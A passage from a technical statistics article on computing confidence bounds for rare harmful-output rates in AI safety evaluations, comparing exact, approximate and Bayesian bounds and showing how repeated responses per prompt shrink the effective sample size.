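| Trial λ | x | Normal tail | Skewness factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.46 | 26.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.375 | 10.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
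| 51.4 | 3.61 | 15.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.334 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 53 | 3.78 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.291 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The solution is 51.4, or a rate of 2.06 in 10,000. Without the skewness factor, the equation would give 54.1. The exact binomial bound is 50.7, so the factor removes most of the excess over the exact bound.

Doukhan and colleagues use plain normal quantiles in one of their confidence intervals. Like Fan and Shao, they require |ln α| to be small compared with n^(1/3). Here, with λ in place of n, |ln α| is 9.9 and 51^(1/3) is only 3.7, so the condition fails and the developer needs the correction.

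Even the corrected bound is not guaranteed to hold at a given sample size. The modern version of Cramér's theorem leaves a relative error of order (1 + x)/√λ, which here is 0.64 times an unspecified constant. The bound of 51.4 happens to be above the exact one, but the theorem does not rule out a result below it.

### The signed-root bound

The Cramér correction improves the exponent x²/2 by adding one term of a series. The *signed root* uses the whole series at once. The developer computes the relative entropy I(q) between the observed rate q and the candidate rate p, and treats

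w = −√(2n · I(q))

as if it were a draw from the standard normal distribution. The minus sign applies when q is below p, and for q above p the sign is plus. The normal tail at w contains the factor e^(−w²/2), which is e^(−n·I(q)), so the exponent is right at any distance from the centre. The normal curve has to supply only the factor in front.

This approximation comes with inequalities that hold at every n and every p. Serov and Zubkov (2012), in *A full proof of universal inequalities for the distribution function*, prove that for k of at least 1 and (k + 1)/n below p,

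Φ(−√(2n · I(k/n))) ≤ P(S ≤ k) ≤ Φ(−√(2n · I((k + 1)/n)))

The upper inequality also holds for k = 0. The two sides differ only in whether k or k + 1 goes into the formula. The result goes back to a 1984 paper by Alfers and Dinges, which Serov and Zubkov describe as almost unknown, hard to read and incomplete in its proofs.

To prove the upper inequality, Serov and Zubkov write the binomial tail as an integral and subtract the normal expression from it. The difference is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Its slope starts negative and changes sign only once, so the difference is negative for all p between 0 and 1. The lower inequality follows from the upper one by swapping failures and harmless outcomes.

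To get an upper bound on the harm rate, let U be the value of p above (S + 1)/n at which the right-hand expression equals α. For any larger p, the expression is below α, and so is the true probability of S or fewer failures. The developer therefore rules out the true rate with probability below α for any number of trials, even a small one.

For small rates, n · I(m/n) is very close to λ − m − m · ln(λ/m), which gives a simple procedure:

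1. Set m = S + 1. With 25 failures, m is 26.
2. Find the normal quantile z for α and compute z²/2. For α = 5 × 10⁻⁵, z is 3.891 and z²/2 is 7.57.
3. Solve λ − m − m · ln(λ/m) = z²/2 for λ above m. At λ = 51.2, the left side is 25.2 − 17.6, which matches.
4. Divide by n. The bound is 2.05 in 10,000.

At five million queries a day, this bound allows about 1,020 harmful outputs daily, compared with about 1,190 for Ganguly and Sutter's.

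Using m = S instead gives 49.8. Since the true tail lies between the two normal expressions, the exact bound lies between 49.8 and 51.2. Serov and Zubkov warn that their upper and lower limits on the tail can differ by a large ratio when k is well below np. At the exact bound of 50.7, the two limits are 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, which differ by a factor of two. But the tail probability changes so quickly with λ that this factor changes the bound by only 1.4 expected failures.

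After a clean test, m is 1. For α = 0.05, the equation λ − 1 − ln λ = 1.353 has the solution λ = 3.65. The signed-root bound is then 3.65/n, about a fifth above the exact bound of 3.00/n.

### Mistakes that make the bound wrong

The signed-root formula uses S + 1 because counts are whole numbers. Using S instead does little harm at 25 failures but a lot at zero. With 25 failures, the bound becomes 49.8, and the probability of error can reach 8 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵. With zero failures and α = 0.05, the bound becomes 1.35/n. A model with an expected failure count just above 1.35 produces no failures in 26% of tests, so the supposed 95% bound can have only 74% coverage. Serov and Zubkov avoid the problem by using the exact probability (1 − p)ⁿ as their lower limit for k = 0.

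The half in the Cramér-corrected equation is just as important. Without it, the bound for 25 failures is 50.7 instead of 51.4. The 50.7 matches the exact value only because two errors nearly cancel. Leaving out the half makes the estimated tail smaller, while stopping the series after the skewness term makes it larger. For a clean test at α = 0.05, leaving out the half gives a bound of 2.15/n, and the error probability can reach almost 12%.

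A more tempting mistake is to use the variance estimated from the observed rate, because the resulting bound is optimal by one published criterion. In *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2021) look for the smallest upper bound on an expected cost, requiring the bound's error probability to fall at a chosen speed. When that speed is slower than exponential in n, the best bound is the observed average plus a margin proportional to the observed standard deviation. They compare bounds by the ratio of their margins, so a bound with twice the necessary margin counts as worse under their criterion, though not under Ganguly and Sutter's.

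For a rare harm, the moderate-deviations bound on the expected count is S + √(2 ln(1/α) · S), where S is the number of failures observed. With 25 failures this gives 47.3, below the exact bound of 50.7. A model with an expected count just above 47.3 would produce 25 or fewer failures with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, nearly six times α. When a test finds no failures, the margin is zero, as it is in the Wald interval.

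The theorem is still correct, because it concerns a fixed cost distribution as the sample grows. Bennouna and Van Parys also compare bounds only at distributions that give every outcome a positive probability, which excludes the data from a clean test. They quote an earlier bound by Maurer and Pontil that holds at every sample size because it adds a term proportional to ln(2/α)/n, where α is the total error. That term is too small to affect the comparison in the limit, but it is the entire bound after a clean test.

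Even without these mistakes, Ganguly and Sutter's bound and the Cramér-corrected bound are poor choices when there are fewer than about ten failures. At α = 5 × 10⁻⁵, Ganguly and Sutter's bound is 17% above the exact bound for 25 failures, 29% above it for ten and 100% above it for zero. The Cramér-corrected bound is 1% above the exact bound for 25 failures and 4% above it for ten, but 27% above it for zero, where the series used for the correction converges slowly.

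## The bounds compared on the same data

The developer's clean test had 10,000 trials, no failures and an error level α of 0.05. The larger test had 250,000 trials, 25 failures and an α of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Applying every method to both tests shows how much the reported bound depends on the formula. The comparison requires the exact bound for tests with failures, the Chernoff bound and two Bayesian bounds.

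### The exact interval

The exact interval dates from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. Its one-sided upper bound U solves

Σ n! / (k! (n − k)!) · Uᵏ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summed over k from 0 to S

The left side is the probability that a model with harm rate U produces S or fewer failures. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) defines the upper limit as the largest rate at which this probability is at least the allowed error. A two-sided interval allows an error of α/2 at each end, and its lower limit is the rate at which S or more failures have probability α/2. If the test produces no failures, the lower limit is zero.

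Nobody has to add up the sum by hand. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, uses an identity that turns it into a quantile of the Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

U = the 1 − α quantile of Beta(S + 1, n − S)

In the Python library SciPy, this bound is `beta.ppf(1 - alpha, S + 1, n - S)`. For small rates and α = 0.05, the bound on the expected count λ is 3.00 after no failures, 4.74 after one, 6.30 after two, 7.75 after three, 9.15 after four and 10.51 after five. Dividing these values by n gives the bound on the harm rate.

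The bound is valid because it inverts the true tail probability, so it is too low with probability below α. If the true λ is 5, the bound is too low only after zero or one failures, so its error probability is e⁻⁵(1 + 5), or 4.0%.

The bound is conservative because failure counts are whole numbers. At λ = 4.7, only a test with no failures gives too low a bound, which happens 0.9% of the time. When λ is below 3.00, the bound is never too low. The error probability comes close to 5% only when λ is just above the bound for some number of failures. Bai and Lam prove that, for this reason, coverage is always strictly higher than the stated level.

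Some two-sided intervals are shorter and still guarantee their coverage, but they have odd properties. According to Thulin, the shortest of them may give a 90% interval that extends outside the 95% interval for the same data.

### The Chernoff bound

The Chernoff bound is the rate at which e^(−n·I(S/n)) equals α, where I is the relative entropy. Exponential tilting already gave this bound, but a second derivation also covers graded scores. For any positive t, a count S of k or less makes e^(−tS) at least e^(−tk). A positive quantity with a small average cannot often be large, so

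P(S ≤ k) ≤ e^(tk) · (1 − p + p·e^(−t))ⁿ

The value of t that makes the right side smallest turns it into e^(−n·I(k/n)). For small rates and at least one failure, the bound on the expected count solves

λ − S − S · ln(λ/S) = ln(1/α)

With 25 failures, the solution is the 54.3 found earlier.

### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing beliefs about p before the test, and updates it with the data. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the updated distribution is Beta(S + a, n − S + b), as though the developer had already seen a failures and b harmless outputs. The 95% upper bound is the 95th percentile of the updated distribution.

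Under the uniform prior, a = b = 1, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The upper bound is then a quantile of Beta(S + 1, n − S + 1), which is the exact bound for the same failures and one more harmless trial. With 10,000 trials, the extra trial changes the bound by one part in 10,000. Thulin describes the exact interval as the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed. Someone who holds a uniform prior can therefore read the exact bound as meaning that p is below U with 95% probability, which would be a misreading without that prior.

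The Jeffreys prior, a = b = ½, puts more weight than the uniform prior on rates near 0 and 1. It gives rates below 1 in 10,000 a prior probability of 0.64%, compared with 0.01% under the uniform prior. For the same clean test, the change of prior alone lowers the upper bound from 3.0 to 1.9 in 10,000.

*On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) argues for Bayesian intervals built from the Beta distribution and notes that the exact interval has excess coverage. A developer who observes no failures needs to justify the choice of prior, because a smaller upper bound on the failure rate is also more convenient to report.

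### Both tests, every method

The table gives bounds in failures per 10,000 trials. The error columns give the probability that a model whose true rate is just above the bound produces no more failures than occurred in the test.

| Method | Clean test: bound | Clean test: error (stated 5%) | 25 failures: bound | 25 failures: error per 100,000 tests (stated 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 | nearly 100% | 1.78 | 109 |
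| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.92 | 15% | 2.00 | 7.2 |
| Wilson | 2.70 | 6.7% | 2.14 | 1.1 |
| Exact | 3.00 | 5.0% | 2.03 | 5.0 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 3.00 | 5.0% | 2.03 | 5.0 |
| Chernoff, relative entropy | 3.00 | 5.0% | 2.17 | 0.7 |
| Normal tail with Cramér correction | 3.14 | 4.3% | 2.06 | 3.4 |
| Signed root | 3.65 | 2.6% | 2.05 | 3.9 |
| Moderate deviations, quadratic | 5.99 | 0.25% | 2.37 | 0.04 |

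For 25 failures, the Wald bound is only 12% below the exact one, but a model with a rate just above the Wald bound would produce 25 or fewer failures about 22 times as often as α allows. The developer chose this α to cover 1,000 kinds of harm with a total error of 5%. If every kind had such a rate and the errors were independent, at least one bound would be too low about 66% of the time.

The quadratic moderate deviations bound, from Ganguly and Sutter, has the opposite fault. It is safe in both tests but wastes data.

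Wilson's bound is too low for the clean test and too high for the test with 25 failures. An expansion by Thulin explains why. For small rates and at least a few failures, the exact bound on the expected count is approximately

S + z√S + (z² + 2)/3

The first two terms of the expansion are the Wald bound. Wilson's formula has roughly z²/2 in place of the third term, (z² + 2)/3, which makes its bound smaller when z is below 2 (α above about 2.3%) and larger when z is above 2. With 25 failures and z = 3.89, the third term adds 5.7 expected failures to the Wald bound, giving 50.2, close to the exact 50.7. The expansion does not apply to a test with no failures.

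### What a guarantee costs

Bai and Lam compare five two-sided intervals for a test with a fixed number of trials: the Wald, Wilson and exact intervals and two of their own, one from a Chernoff inequality and one from the Berry–Esseen theorem. The exact interval and both new ones are valid for every sample size, although the Berry–Esseen interval requires p below one half. The Wald and Wilson intervals have no such guarantee.

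Their Chernoff interval uses a simpler and looser inequality than the one with relative entropy. On the scale of expected counts, its upper limit is

S + L + √(L² + 2LS), with L = ln(2/α)

For small rates this is Ganguly and Sutter's upper bound, with the error split between the two ends of the interval. The two papers derive the formula differently, and Bai and Lam's proof covers tests of any size rather than only the limit, as Ganguly and Sutter's does. Bai and Lam call the interval extremely conservative and advise against using it in practice.

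With S observed failures, the Wald margin is about z/√S as a fraction of the observed rate, so for a 95% interval it is 39% with 25 failures and 20% with 100. The upper limits of the Wilson and Berry–Esseen intervals differ from the Wald limit by at most a constant divided by n. As a fraction of the observed rate, that difference shrinks like 1/S, faster than the margin itself. The Chernoff margin is wider than the Wald margin by the same proportion however many failures there are, about 39% at the 95% level.

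Bai and Lam conclude that the Wald upper limit is not far from a valid one. That is true with many failures, but with few, the correction of a constant divided by n is large relative to the Wald limit. When the test finds no failures, the Wald limit is zero and the correction is the whole bound.

In their simulations, the true rate was one in a million and the tests ranged from 5 million to 100 million trials. They simulated 100,000 tests of each size and counted how often each nominal 95% interval contained the true rate.

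| Expected count λ | Wald | Wilson | Exact | Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

The Berry–Esseen interval contained the true rate every time, partly because its lower limit is always zero. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval to anyone who must guarantee the confidence level, because it was the tightest valid interval. They recommend Wilson's interval otherwise.

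Thulin shows that, in large samples, the exact upper bound's guarantee makes it on average 1/(2n) higher than the Jeffreys bound and two other good approximate bounds. This difference equals half an expected failure in n samples at any confidence level. The gap is larger in the two tests here, at 0.7 expected failures for the test with 25 failures and 1.1 for the test with none.

McGrath and Burke report a much larger difference in sample size. They find that the exact interval needs about 40% more trials than Wald's or Wilson's to estimate a rate to within 40% of its value, or an expected count of 34 instead of 24 or 25. Most of this gap appears to come from how they measure the margin. The exact interval needs an expected count of 34 to bring its upper limit within 40% of the rate, but Wilson's interval needs about the same. Wilson's figure of 25 applies only if the margin is half the interval's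 total width, and by that measure the exact interval needs about 27.

Lowering α until an approximate interval guarantees its stated coverage does not help either. For 1,000 to 1,500 trials, Thulin finds that the two-sided Jeffreys interval needs an α of about 0.04 to guarantee 95% coverage. In one example, with a rate of one half and a target width of 0.04, the adjusted interval needs 186 more observations than the exact interval.

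### Guaranteed or average coverage

Bowyer and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for evaluations of language models and call the exact interval overly conservative. They agree with Bai and Lam about how the intervals behave, but they want coverage close to 95% on average over many rates, whereas Bai and Lam want at least 95% at every possible rate.

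There is a reasonable case for judging intervals by their average coverage. Thulin notes that statisticians already accept this elsewhere, since popular methods such as the bootstrap reach their stated confidence only approximately. Someone who reads hundreds of benchmark results may care more about the overall share of correct intervals than about the worst case. Supporters of average coverage also argue that the worst case often occurs when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, a range they consider uninteresting.

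For rare harms, coverage at rates close to 0 matters most. Thulin calculated the lowest coverage of nominal 95% intervals for rates between 1% and 99%. With 250 trials, it was about 88% for the Jeffreys interval and 93% for Wilson's. Even with 2,000 trials, neither interval's lowest coverage was above 94%. The basic simulation by Bowyer and colleagues draws rates uniformly, so very few fall below 1%.

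The simulation also favours one of the recommended methods, the uniform-prior interval. A Bayesian interval has exactly its stated coverage on average when the true rates are drawn from the prior it is built on. The simulation drew its rates from a uniform prior, so the uniform-prior interval was certain to do well. Its good result is little evidence of how it would perform for a developer whose models have harm rates near 1 in 10,000.

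For upper bounds, though, the two recommendations can agree. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior, and its upper limit is almost identical to the exact one, so a developer who reports only an upper bound can use either. The excess width they object to is at the lower end, where the exact limit uses Beta(S, n − S + 1) and the uniform-prior limit uses Beta(S + 1, n − S + 1), a difference of one failure.

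Wilson's formula is less safe for lower bounds. After one failure, its one-sided 95% lower bound on the expected count is 0.22, while the exact one is 0.05. A model with an expected count just below 0.22 produces at least one failure in 20% of tests, so the error rate of Wilson's bound can reach 20% instead of the stated 5%. An outside critic who argues from a single failure that the harm rate is at least some value should use the exact lower bound.

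I'm not sure a release decision about a catastrophic harm should ever rest on average coverage.

### The case for moderate deviations

At small error levels, the moderate deviations interval is clearly better than the Wald interval. Ganguly and Sutter discuss the common shortcut of putting a tiny α into the normal formula. In an example, they show that the resulting interval has the same width as theirs to first order as the sample grows, but the central limit theorem justifies the normal interval only for a fixed α. With 25 failures, the two bounds still differ greatly. The Wald bound is 19.5 expected failures above the observed count, and the moderate deviations bound is 34.3 above.

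The theory also gives a simple formula for planning. Suppose the developer expects a harm rate of p₁ and wants an upper bound below p₀. For small rates, the quadratic bound requires

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) · p₀ / (p₀ − p₁)²

The quadratic formula gives about 396,000 trials for a bound of 2 in 10,000 from an observed rate of 1 in 10,000 at α = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The exact bound requires about 261,000. The Wald formula gives about 151,000, which is far too few. The relative-entropy Chernoff bound also has a simple planning formula, n = ln(1/α)/I, where I is the relative entropy of p₁ with respect to p₀. It gives about 323,000, so the quadratic formula is not the best simple choice even for planning.

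For independent yes-or-no trials, where software can compute the exact bound, moderate deviations bounds have no role left except as rough checks.

They have more to offer when no exact distribution exists, as with graded scores, weighted samples and dependent data. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 responses for harm from 0 to 1, and 100 of them score 0.1 while the rest score 0. The average score is 0.0010. At α = 0.05, the upper bounds on the true average are as follows:

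| Method | Upper bound on the average score |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.0012 |
| Moderate deviations, for bounded scores | 0.0016 |
| Chernoff, relative entropy | 0.0020 |

The normal bound does not account for high scores that the test happened to miss. If the model also had a 2 in 10,000 chance of producing a response that scores 1, the true average would be about 0.0012, yet 13.5% of tests would show no such response. Ganguly and Sutter's formula does account for missed high scores, because its bound comes from the worst distribution still compatible with the data. Here, that distribution gives a score of 1 a probability of 5.7 in 10,000.

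The Chernoff bound works for graded scores because e^(−tx) is at most 1 − x + x·e^(−t) for every score x between 0 and 1, so the earlier derivation holds with the sum of the scores in place of S. The Chernoff bound is valid at every sample size, but it treats a hundred scores of 0.1 like ten scores of 1, and so overstates the variation. The moderate deviations bound is about 18% lower here because it uses the actual spread of the scores, but it has no finite-sample guarantee.

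Weighted samples, in which some prompts count for more than others, pose a similar problem. If the largest possible weight is known, dividing every weighted outcome by it gives scores between 0 and 1, and the Chernoff bound applies, but the bound is loose if a few weights are very large.

With dependent data, the exact, Chernoff and signed-root bounds all lose their guarantees. Ganguly and Sutter's framework can still apply, so the theory has the most to add here. One of their motivating problems is to estimate the long-run average cost of a decision process from its recorded behaviour, where each state depends on earlier ones. But the developer needs a moderate deviation principle for that particular process. The guarantee again holds only in the limit, and it is hardest for a developer to check in this setting.

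### Which bound to use

| Data | Failures S | Error level α | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent yes-or-no trials | 0 | Any | Exact: 1 − α^(1/n) |
| Independent yes-or-no trials | 1 or more | Any | Exact: Beta quantile |
| Independent yes-or-no trials, average coverage is enough | Any | About 0.05 | Wilson, or Bayesian with a uniform prior |
| Independent yes-or-no trials | 100 or more | About 0.05 | Wald is also accurate |
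| Independent scores or weighted outcomes with a known maximum | Any | Any | Chernoff, for a guarantee at every sample size |
| Independent scores, mostly far below the maximum | Many nonzero scores | Small | Moderate deviations, without a finite-sample guarantee |
| Dependent trials | Any | Any | Moderate deviations if a theorem covers the process; otherwise count independent groups as the trials |

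## Repeated prompts and clustered failures

Every guaranteed bound so far assumes independent trials. Even without an attacker, the way a developer builds a test can violate that assumption. Developers often collect several responses to each prompt or write many prompts from one template. A model that fails once in such a group is more likely to fail again in it, so failures cluster.

The dependence between related samples can be strong. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 responses per prompt, and its 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each rule. A model that got one question right usually got the rule's other questions right too, which reduced the effective number of questions to about 130, a fortieth of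 the total. Neither work measures harmful outputs, but Kaur points out that safety benchmarks are also built from a modest number of templates and paraphrases.

### A clean test of 100 prompts

Suppose 1% of the prompts in a population make the model fail 10% of the time, and the rest never do. The harm rate per response is p = 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The developer draws 100 prompts at random and collects 100 responses to each.

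If the 10,000 responses were independent, the chance of a clean test would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 0.005%. But the test is almost certain to be clean whenever the sample contains no vulnerable prompt, which happens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰. Adding the tiny chance that a vulnerable prompt produces 100 harmless responses gives

P(S = 0) = (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36.6%

For a clean test of 10,000 trials, the exact bound is 3.0 in 10,000, the Wilson bound is 2.7 and the quadratic moderate deviations bound is 6.0, all below the true rate of 10 in 10,000. Even at a stricter error level of α = 5 × 10⁻⁵, the exact bound is 9.9 in 10,000, still below the true rate, so a bound with a stated error of 5 in 100,000 is wrong in more than a third of tests. No interval formula for independent trials can fix this, because its only inputs are S = 0 and n = 10,000.

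The exact bound is still correct if the claim is limited to a fixed list of prompts. Repeated responses to those prompts can be independent, and a test with no failures shows with 95% confidence that the average failure rate over these 100 prompts is below 0.03%. The test gives far weaker evidence about prompts that the developer did not draw.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians have long had a correction for clustering. Let m be the number of responses per prompt and ρ the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Here the clusters are prompts, so ρ is the variance of the prompt-level rate θ divided by p(1 − p).

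*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the correction in two lines. The variance of one prompt's failure count is the sum of m variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). The total is

m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The bracketed term is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would estimate p with the same precision.

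1. In the example, θ has variance 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001², or 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing by p(1 − p) gives ρ = 0.099.
2. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.099, or 10.8.
3. The effective sample size is 10,000/10.8, or 925.
4. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/925, or 0.32%.

If the prompts have different numbers of responses, an average that weights each cluster by its size is a safer choice for m than the plain average, because large clusters add more to the variance than small ones. In the data of *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), documents have 14.8 sentences on average, but 26.4 when weighted this way.

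When a test finds no failures, step 4 is safe if ρ is known. A prompt's chance of failing at least once is at least the square of its mean failure count divided by the mean of the squared count. For small p, this ratio is about mp divided by the design effect, so the chance of a test with no failures is at most about e^(−p × effective sample size).

That argument covers only zero failures. When there are failures, some developers put the effective sample size into the exact formula and scale S down by the same factor. Ten failures in the example would become 0.925 failures in 925 trials. Software can compute an interval from these numbers because the Beta quantile is defined for fractions, but the interval is no longer exact. The guarantee depends on the binomial distribution of a whole number of independent trials, and the design effect matches only the variance of the clustered count, not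 its tail. Kaur therefore advises computing the exact interval on the actual counts and reporting a separate interval that models the clustering. If those counts are of responses, however, the exact interval still has the fault shown in the example, and the developer should not present it as a bound for new prompts.

### Why a clean test cannot supply ρ

A sample with no failures has no variance between or within prompts, so the estimate of the correlation ρ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Every value of ρ fits the data equally well, because a harm rate near zero makes a sample with no failures nearly certain whatever the correlation. Clustered standard errors, the correction in Miller's guide, are zero for such a sample.

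Even when a sample contains a few failures, the bound may be too low. If one prompt in 1,000 always fails and every other prompt fails 0.1% of the time, p is 0.2%. A sample of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of including none that always fail. In that case, the developer would typically see about ten scattered failures, estimate that ρ is close to zero and report a bound of about 0.17%, which is below the true rate.

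Using a ρ estimated from a more common kind of failure is also risky, because the correlation depends on the event. *The Exceedance Design Effect* compares samples of whole documents with samples of single sentences. Sampling whole documents reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 for a score cutoff that 20% of sentences exceed, but only 1.6 for one that 5% exceed, so the rarer event was less clustered in these data. A rare harm could instead be more clustered than a common one if only a handful of prompts can produce it. The paper also found that two standard estimators of ρ disagreed where the correlation varied between documents.

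### The beta-binomial model

The *beta-binomial model* describes the whole distribution of failures per prompt. Each prompt has its own rate θ, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and its responses are independent given θ. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this model for repeated jailbreak attempts. Averaging over θ gives the probability of k failures in m responses:

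P(k) = m! / (k! (m − k)!) · B(k + a, m − k + b) / B(a, b)

Here B is the Beta function, a standard integral that software can compute. The harm rate is p = a/(a + b) and the correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). After a clean test of K prompts, the developer can compute an upper bound as follows:

1. Choose a value of ρ from outside the test and set s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, which equals a + b.
2. For a candidate rate p, multiply together the factors 1 − ps/(s + i) for i from 0 to m − 1. The product is the chance that one prompt gives m harmless responses.
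3. Raise the product to the power K.
4. Increase p until the result falls to α.

With ρ = 0.099 and α = 0.05, the beta-binomial bound for the 100 × 100 test is 0.13%. Kaur calls the beta-binomial model the principled route and the design effect a first-order heuristic, but the model can be the riskier choice for a clean test because its bound depends on the shape of the Beta distribution as well as on p and ρ. At the example's true p and ρ, the model puts the probability of a clean test at 10%, but the actual probability is 37%. Under the Beta distribution, about 2.3% of prompts would fail at least once in 100 responses, compared with only 1% in the example. If 1.3% of prompts failed 10% of the time, the harm rate would be just above the beta-binomial bound, and 27% of tests would still be clean.

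Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian version of the model on simulated benchmarks with clustered questions. They drew the overall rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and a concentration d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, then drew each cluster's rate from a Beta distribution whose two parameters sum to d. A smaller d makes outcomes within a cluster more correlated, since the correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + d). They used the same number and sizes of datasets as in their simulation of independent questions.

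To compute the Bayesian interval, they drew 10,000 pairs of overall rate and d from the priors and weighted each pair by the beta-binomial probability of the observed counts. They then resampled the pairs by weight and took percentiles. This was the only method to reach its stated coverage at every dataset size. The Wilson, exact and ordinary normal intervals all ignore the clusters and had the wrong coverage. The normal interval with clustered standard errors also had less than its stated coverage on small datasets.

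The Bayesian interval still did well when the overall rates were drawn from distributions other than its prior. But the clusters always followed the Beta shape that the analysis assumed, so the simulation did not test the weakness in the 100 × 100 example. It also hardly covered rare failures, like the simulation of independent questions. With these priors, a clean 100 × 100 test gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.6%. That figure depends heavily on the prior on d, because the data contain no information about ρ.

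### Counting prompts instead of responses

The developer can avoid estimating ρ by treating each prompt as one trial and bounding the per-prompt rate. For 100 clean prompts, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%.

This is a bound on the share of prompts that fail at least once in 100 responses. The per-response rate p cannot exceed that share, so 2.95% also bounds p. The bound is very loose in the example, but only a further assumption could lower it. If 2.9% of prompts failed every time, 5.3% of tests would still produce no failures. One response per prompt would have given the same guaranteed bound, so the other 9,900 responses did not lower it.

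The same clean test therefore supports bounds that differ by a factor of about 100, depending on what the developer assumes. The true rate in the example is 0.10%.

| Method | Assumptions | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, n = 10,000 | Independent responses (false here) | 0.030% |
| Beta-binomial | ρ = 0.099 and a Beta shape | 0.13% |
| Rule of three with the design effect | ρ = 0.099 | 0.32% |
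| Quadratic moderate deviations, variance times the design effect | ρ = 0.099 and a large-sample limit | 0.65% |
| Clustered Bayesian | Priors for p and ρ, and a Beta shape | 1.6% |
| Exact, n = 100 prompts | Independent prompts | 2.95% |

### Two rates in the Claude 2 disclosure

Per-prompt and per-response rates are easy to confuse. In Anthropic's figures for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts were flagged, with five responses to each prompt. The per-prompt rate is 1.2%, and the per-response rate is unknown. Dividing the four flagged prompts by the 1,640 responses gives 0.24%, which is neither rate.

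The model card contains a hint of clustering. According to Kaur, it describes one flagged prompt that disrupted the model in about half of the responses sampled for it, while most of the 328 prompts produced no flagged responses. If the other three flagged prompts behaved the same way, ρ would be about 0.5 and the design effect about 3, so the 1,640 responses would carry about as much information as 550 independent ones.

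Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the disclosures gave the information about dependence needed to interpret the rate. Kaur asks developers to publish the trial unit, the failure count in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, and ρ or an upper bound on it.

### More prompts or more responses

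The design effect also helps in planning a test, because it shows that the effective number of trials per prompt approaches 1/ρ as m grows and never exceeds it. In the example, that limit is about 10, and the 100 responses per prompt were equivalent to 9.25 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a much lower limit when language models judged the same item ten times. On one benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, which makes asking the same judge again a poor way to reduce its errors.

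With the same 10,000 responses, the developer in the example could have spread the test over more prompts.

| Prompts × responses each | Effective sample size | Chance of a clean test at p = 0.1% | Guaranteed 95% bound on p after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 925 | 36.6% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 5,290 | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 × 1 | 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.030% |

New prompts cost more than new responses if people have to write them. When a new prompt costs c times as much as a response, the choice of m that minimises the variance for a given budget is

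m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.099, the best choice is about 3 responses per prompt when a prompt costs the same as a response, and about 30 when it costs 100 times as much. This formula accounts only for variance. A developer who needs a guaranteed bound without knowing ρ should use as many different prompts as possible.

Extra responses are more useful when the question is about particular prompts, for example how often an attacker who repeats a known jailbreak will succeed. The developer also needs two or more responses to at least some prompts to estimate ρ. Paired comparisons of models are an exception to all this, and *Who Gets Named* did not apply the design effect to them.

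### What limit theorems for dependent trials require

Poisson approximations can tolerate some dependence. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1990), in *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method*, assign each trial a neighbourhood of trials that it may depend on. With λ as the expected count, they prove

|P(S = 0) − e^(−λ)| ≤ min(1, 1/λ) · (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)

The term b₁ grows with the size of the neighbourhoods, b₂ is the expected number of ordered pairs of neighbours that both fail, and b₃ measures any dependence between a trial and those outside its neighbourhood. In the 100 × 100 test, the neighbourhood is the set of responses to one prompt. This gives λ = 10, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 99 and b₃ = 0, so the theorem bounds the difference between two probabilities by 10, which is uninformative because that difference can't exceed 1. The bound is large mainly because of b₂, since each failure comes with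 an average of 9.9 others on the same prompt. A good Poisson approximation needs that average to be well below 1.

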